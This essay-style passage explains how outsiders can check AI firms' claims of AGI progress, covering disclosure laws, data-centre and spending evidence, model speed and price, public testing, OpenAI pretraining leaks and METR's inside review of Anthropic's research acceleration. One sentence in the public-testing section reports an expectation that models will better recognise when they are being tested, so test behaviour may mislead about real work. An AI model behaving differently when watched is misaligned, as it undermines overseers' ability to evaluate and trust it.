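The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in requiring disclosure. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document the architecture, number of parameters, training process, data and compute, and give this information to the EU's AI Office if it asks. The European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. Developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations must also notify the Commission, test for serious risks and report serious incidents.

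The public gets much less. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, but under the Act this summary should take account of trade secrets and need not be technically detailed. On the official template, developers report the amount of training text in one of three bands: under a billion tokens, from a billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. GPT-3 and Chinchilla would both fall in the middle band, though Chinchilla was trained on nearly five times as much text. Qwen3 would be in the top band, as would a model trained on all usable text. The AI Office may have the precise figures, but its officials are legally required to keep them confidential.

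California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic AI risk in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played in them. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe the kind of information removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours.

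Neither state law makes a firm publish its model sizes, training compute or losses. SB 53's threshold may also miss important models. If the figure that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish gave for most of the Claude models of 2026, under $10^{26}$ operations each, includes reinforcement learning, then those models fall below it, even the ones that advanced the frontier. The estimate for Microsoft's base model is below it too. As methods improve, a threshold in raw compute will catch fewer of the models that matter. (Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway.)

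Firms have also challenged disclosure laws in court. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post a general description of their training data. xAI sued to block it at the end of 2025, arguing that the state was taking its trade secrets.

SB 53 protects some employees from punishment by their firm if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It would not protect an employee who told the public that a very expensive training run had produced no improvement.

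## What outsiders can check for themselves

Outsiders can photograph a data centre, read a company's accounts, time a model's replies and test the model themselves, all without waiting for an employee to speak up. Firms have also let a few outsiders inside. Evidence that is harder for a firm to hide usually bears less directly on what its models can do. For example, anyone can count cooling fans in a satellite photograph, but the count doesn't show how well a model reasons. Internal test results are much more informative, but the firm chooses who sees them.

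### Chips, data centres and power

A large data centre needs permits, a grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment. Epoch AI reads the permits, counts the cooling units in satellite photographs and works out how much power a site can use. That gives a limit on the training run the site could support. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of servers, networking and cooling, so a 100-megawatt site can run about 70,000 of them. If each performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its maximum, a 90-day run comes to

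$$70{,}000\times 4\times10^{14}\times 90\times 86{,}400\approx 2\times10^{26}\ \text{operations}.$$

Outsiders can also use this kind of evidence to catch false statements. In April 2025 the mayor of Memphis said that xAI was running only 15 gas turbines at its data centre there. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, published thermal images that showed 33 turbines giving off heat.

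The figure for a site is only an upper limit on the computing used for a training run, because a firm may also use its chips to answer customers or run experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, most of it on research, and that less than half of the research spending went to the final training runs of released models. A run can also be too small to notice. The 16,000 chips that reportedly trained Microsoft's new base model would draw about 32 megawatts at two kilowatts each, or 3% of a one-gigawatt campus. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, an upper limit on compute soon stops being a useful limit on a model's ability.

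### Filings and spending

Publicly traded companies have to publish accounts, which sometimes reveal information about their private partners' finances. In October 2025 Microsoft reported that its stake in OpenAI had reduced its quarterly profit by $3.1 billion, because accounting rules required it to record a share of OpenAI's losses. With a stake of about 27%, this implies that OpenAI lost about $11.5 billion in three months. The stake had been larger until shortly before, and at 32.5% the implied loss is $9.5 billion. Such losses can include non-cash items, so the calculation gives a rough idea of OpenAI's finances but not of how much it spent on training.

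Heavy spending is some evidence that managers who have seen unpublished results expect more progress. It is weak evidence for AGI, since a firm that only expected to sell today's models to more people would also need data centres.

Revenue is closer to usefulness, because customers pay for work they want done. According to Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026 (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, 2026). But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's rising share of the total is enough to make the combined rate climb. Suppose one firm earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows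 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither firm's own growth rate has changed.

### Prices and speed

A model's speed gives a clue to its size. To produce each token, the chips must read the parameters they are using from memory, so

$$\text{parameters in use}\;\lesssim\;\frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes per parameter}\times\text{tokens per second}}.$$

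Eight H100s can together read about $2.7\times10^{13}$ bytes a second. If a model stored at one byte per parameter generates 100 tokens a second on them, it can use at most about 270 billion parameters per token.

An outsider can measure only the tokens per second and has to guess the rest. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, so its speed would suggest a much smaller model. Some firms have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together, whereas the formula assumes one reading of the parameters per token.

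Price is a rougher clue to a model's size. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it charged 30 times as much for input as it did for GPT-4o, and people rightly concluded that the model was very large. Four months later, OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%. OpenAI said the model was the same but now cheaper to run, and ARC Prize retested it and found no change in its scores. Someone who inferred size from price would have concluded instead that OpenAI had substituted a smaller model.

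### Tests through public access

Anyone with an account can test a released model on their own problems. If the problems are new, success is strong evidence of ability. Failure is weaker evidence of inability, because a better prompt or different memory settings might have changed the result, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

Public access also lets outsiders check whether a firm's announced score came from the product it released. In April 2025, Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' replies. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. LMArena later tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

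Small tests have wide margins of error. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 79%, so another model that scores 75% may be no better. An outsider who spends $50 may also see much less than the same model can do with a larger budget. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of the company's agents a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. According to Free Press Journal, Jakub Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them. If they do, their behaviour in tests may become a poorer guide to their behaviour at work.

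Outsiders can use public results to detect changes in the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a straight line and one that keeps getting steeper, to four measures of ability and checked which best predicted results it had held back. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. This method can't distinguish a better training technique from more compute spent on the old one, since both would make the curve steeper.

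Checking from outside also misses whatever a firm hasn't released. METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues covers only public models. Two weeks earlier, METR published a report on Anthropic that included unreleased models, and including them changed its estimate.

### Open-weight models that reproduce a result

If another developer gets the same result and publishes the model's parameters, outsiders no longer have to rely on the first developer's claim that the result is possible. OpenAI announced o1's scores in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and a paper on its method. For one version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning on checkable tasks directly to a base model, without first training it on example conversations. R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6%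 to 71% during this training. Anyone with enough hardware could download the model and test it.

R1 is good evidence that this method can produce useful long reasoning, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI used the same one. DeepSeek also kept its training data private. It later acknowledged that the web pages in that data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so some of R1's ability may have come from the models it was reproducing.

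Failure to reproduce a result is harder to interpret. The original claim may be false, or the second team may have lacked the compute or not known a technique the first team used. Reproduction also takes months, and most people have to decide well before then whether they believe a claim of AGI.

### Leaks about OpenAI's pretraining

A leak doesn't need the firm's permission, but its accuracy depends on what the source saw and why they talked. Outsiders seldom get the chance to check one. They did in November 2026, when OpenAI published its loss series, which covers the period of two well-known reports about the company's training.

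In November 2024, The Information and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was disappointing people inside the company. Bloomberg said OpenAI did not consider Orion as big a step up as GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5. Sam Altman responded on X that there was "no wall". OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 the following February.

The second report came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. The firm wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a new, widely deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024.

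The loss figures support Bloomberg's comparison well. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from 0.99 to 0.91, and by about 0.034 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, less than half as much. OpenAI hasn't published its forecast for GPT-4.5, so we can't tell whether the model fell short of it. In April 2025 three OpenAI staff said publicly that the model had met its target, which they described as being ten times smarter than GPT-4. The loss may have fallen as much as planned, and the disappointment may have been about what people could do with the model.

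The series also fits SemiAnalysis's claim, though it can't confirm all of it. Mowshowitz points out a nearly flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which we would expect if OpenAI kept building on similar base models. But a new run that produced a smaller, cheaper model with the same loss would look identical in the series, and OpenAI hasn't said which products share a run, how much compute each took or how many runs failed. SemiAnalysis's claim also depends on the words "widely deployed", because OpenAI did complete a large run, GPT-4.5, but withdrew it from its developer service after a few months.

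Pretraining itself had not stopped working, though many readers of both reports concluded that it had. OpenAI's loss fell below 0.8 in 2026 and has since reached about 0.73. The break in the trend that Cotra and Denain found comes in February 2026, three months after SemiAnalysis published its claim. In November 2025 The Information had reported, from another leak, that OpenAI was developing a model code-named Shallotpeat partly to fix bugs in its pretraining. This was a hint that engineers could fix the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw treats his remark as evidence for the catching-up explanation of the steeper curve.

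The leaks were accurate about OpenAI's past but were a poor guide to the whole field's next year. The figures that support them also come from OpenAI, which weakens the check. Microsoft got a plausible score for its own base model on the same test set, which is some reassurance about the test, but nobody outside OpenAI has repeated the measurements of OpenAI's models.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

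From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, the compute used for training in each area, records of how efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become, and the company's spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, but not about particularly sensitive topics. Mowshowitz reproduces METR's list. Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for data.

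METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which consists largely of tasks with checkable answers. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

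METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so someone who watched only Anthropic's data centres would have missed it. Compute was still growing and presumably still contributing to progress, but its growth had not sped up. If growing compute had accounted for half of the old rate of progress, for example, it would still contribute 0.5 times that rate now. To reach 1.9 times the old rate, everything else would have to contribute 1.4 times the old rate, nearly three times as much as before.

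METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stresses that this share is very uncertain. If the estimate is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without that help. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Its finding is good evidence that models can speed up the research that improves them, which is one premise of the indirect version of the claim. So far models have mostly done this by assisting people, and METR did not examine whether the research was closing the gaps between current systems and AGI.

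Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, where users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and it had good reason to distrust such answers. In a trial it ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of them. Afterwards they believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with them. (Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the summary.) The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

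The polls and the index don't necessarily conflict. If AI made half of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, such as waiting for training runs to finish, the whole would go

$$\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/12}\approx 1.85$$

times as fast.

METR also lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction, which are given in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive than it was, but the index has also sometimes understated improvements in real use. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), an outsider, suggests that a smaller acceleration also fits the points on METR's public chart well, with one jump when the larger Mythos models arrived and then growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

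### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and say whether they depended on anything missing. Its conclusions did depend on missing material, and METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Even the full evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together, so a reader can't assume that the missing pages would settle the matter.

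Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". That concern is reasonable for a list of methods but less convincing for a single measure of progress, such as the loss curve that Anthropic itself published a month later. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had suspected that METR's full report contained figures of this kind. If he was right, Anthropic published the same kind of information it had just removed from the report.

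METR's funding and its record of disagreeing with Anthropic both bear on how far we should trust it. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from the firms it evaluates, though they give it access and free use of their models (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample. For that review, METR had seen an unpublished supplement that included results of Anthropic's internal monitoring (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). After reading both versions of Anthropic's August risk report, METR said that the public one understated how much progress was accelerating.

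That last criticism shows the value of inside access, because no outsider could have compared the two versions. The main finding is less clearly against Anthropic's interest. It embarrassed Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace, but it came three weeks before a share offering, and investors may have been glad to hear that the company's models were improving twice as fast.

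### Embedded evaluators

The independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September would work inside the firms for longer. McCandlish says METR's investigation began before that commitment and is separate from it. An evaluator who stays can see results as they arrive, including those from failed training runs, rather than reconstruct them later from the records the firm kept.

Much depends on the terms between the firm and the evaluator. It would help if they agreed in advance on a few figures that the evaluator always publishes, such as the loss on a fixed test and the success rate on ordinary research tasks. The firm then couldn't drop a figure because it had turned out badly. Evaluators should also be free to list the requests that the firm refused.

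Evaluators could also run experiments that outsiders can't. For example, they could give a firm's private base model the test of repeated attempts described earlier, and publish only the success rates.

Any such arrangement needs several firms to take part, or the most open one attracts all the criticism. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam bases his case on data from OpenAI and Google. He says he uses little from Anthropic because it hasn't released figures of the same detail and quality.

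### Weighing a claim

We can put rough numbers on how much each kind of evidence should change our minds. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a firm says it has a system close to AGI, and before hearing this we thought there was a 20% chance that it did. Firms with such a system would nearly always say so, with a probability of 0.9. But firms without one also like to sound confident, so the probability of the same boast from them is 0.6. By Bayes' rule,

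$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{boast})=\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.6}\approx 27\%.$$

Suppose that instead of the boast we have an independent test, which an AGI would pass with probability 0.8 and a lesser system with probability 0.1. A pass raises our belief that the system is an AGI from 20% to 67%. The last column of the table gives our belief after each kind of evidence, starting from 20%.

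| Evidence (invented numbers) | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm boasts | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| The system passes an independent test | 0.8 | 0.1 | 67% |
| Both, if unrelated | 0.72 | 0.06 | 75% |
| The system fails the independent test | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5% |
| The firm reports a pass but ran ten such tests | about 1 | 0.65 | 28% |

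The bottom row shows why the number of tests a firm ran matters. A lesser system has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten unrelated tests, so a single pass picked from the ten is hardly better evidence than an unsupported claim. A pass is also weaker evidence if the firm trained its system on similar tasks. A lesser system's chance of passing might then be 50% instead of 10%, and a pass would raise our belief only to 29%.

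The starting estimate also matters. Someone who began at 2% would reach only 14% after the independent test. Two people can therefore read the same result correctly and still disagree, but they should at least agree on which further test would be worth running. Newspaper reports that only repeat an announcement add no further evidence.

### Questions to put to a claim of AGI

These questions apply to any claim that a private system is, or is close to, general intelligence.

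- What does the firm mean by AGI, and did it choose that definition before it had the result?
- Which model and harness produced the result, and can anyone outside the firm use them?
- Who chose the tasks, and who marked the answers?
- How many tasks did the system attempt in all, how many tries did it get at each, and what did they cost?
- What had it practised on? If the firm won't disclose the training data, has anybody tried the system on a kind of problem invented after training ended?
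- What did people contribute? Someone may have picked the problem, steered the work or recognised the one good answer among many.
- Does the system succeed where no program can check the answer and feedback takes months?
- Can it learn a job over those months and keep what it has learned?
- Which stage of training produced the improvement? A system that relies on a new way of learning may be an AGI without showing that scaling dialogue-trained models was enough.
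- Who gains if people believe the claim, and would the firm have said the same thing if it were false?
- If investigators went in, what did the firm refuse to show them, and which of their conclusions depend on pages that nobody else can read?
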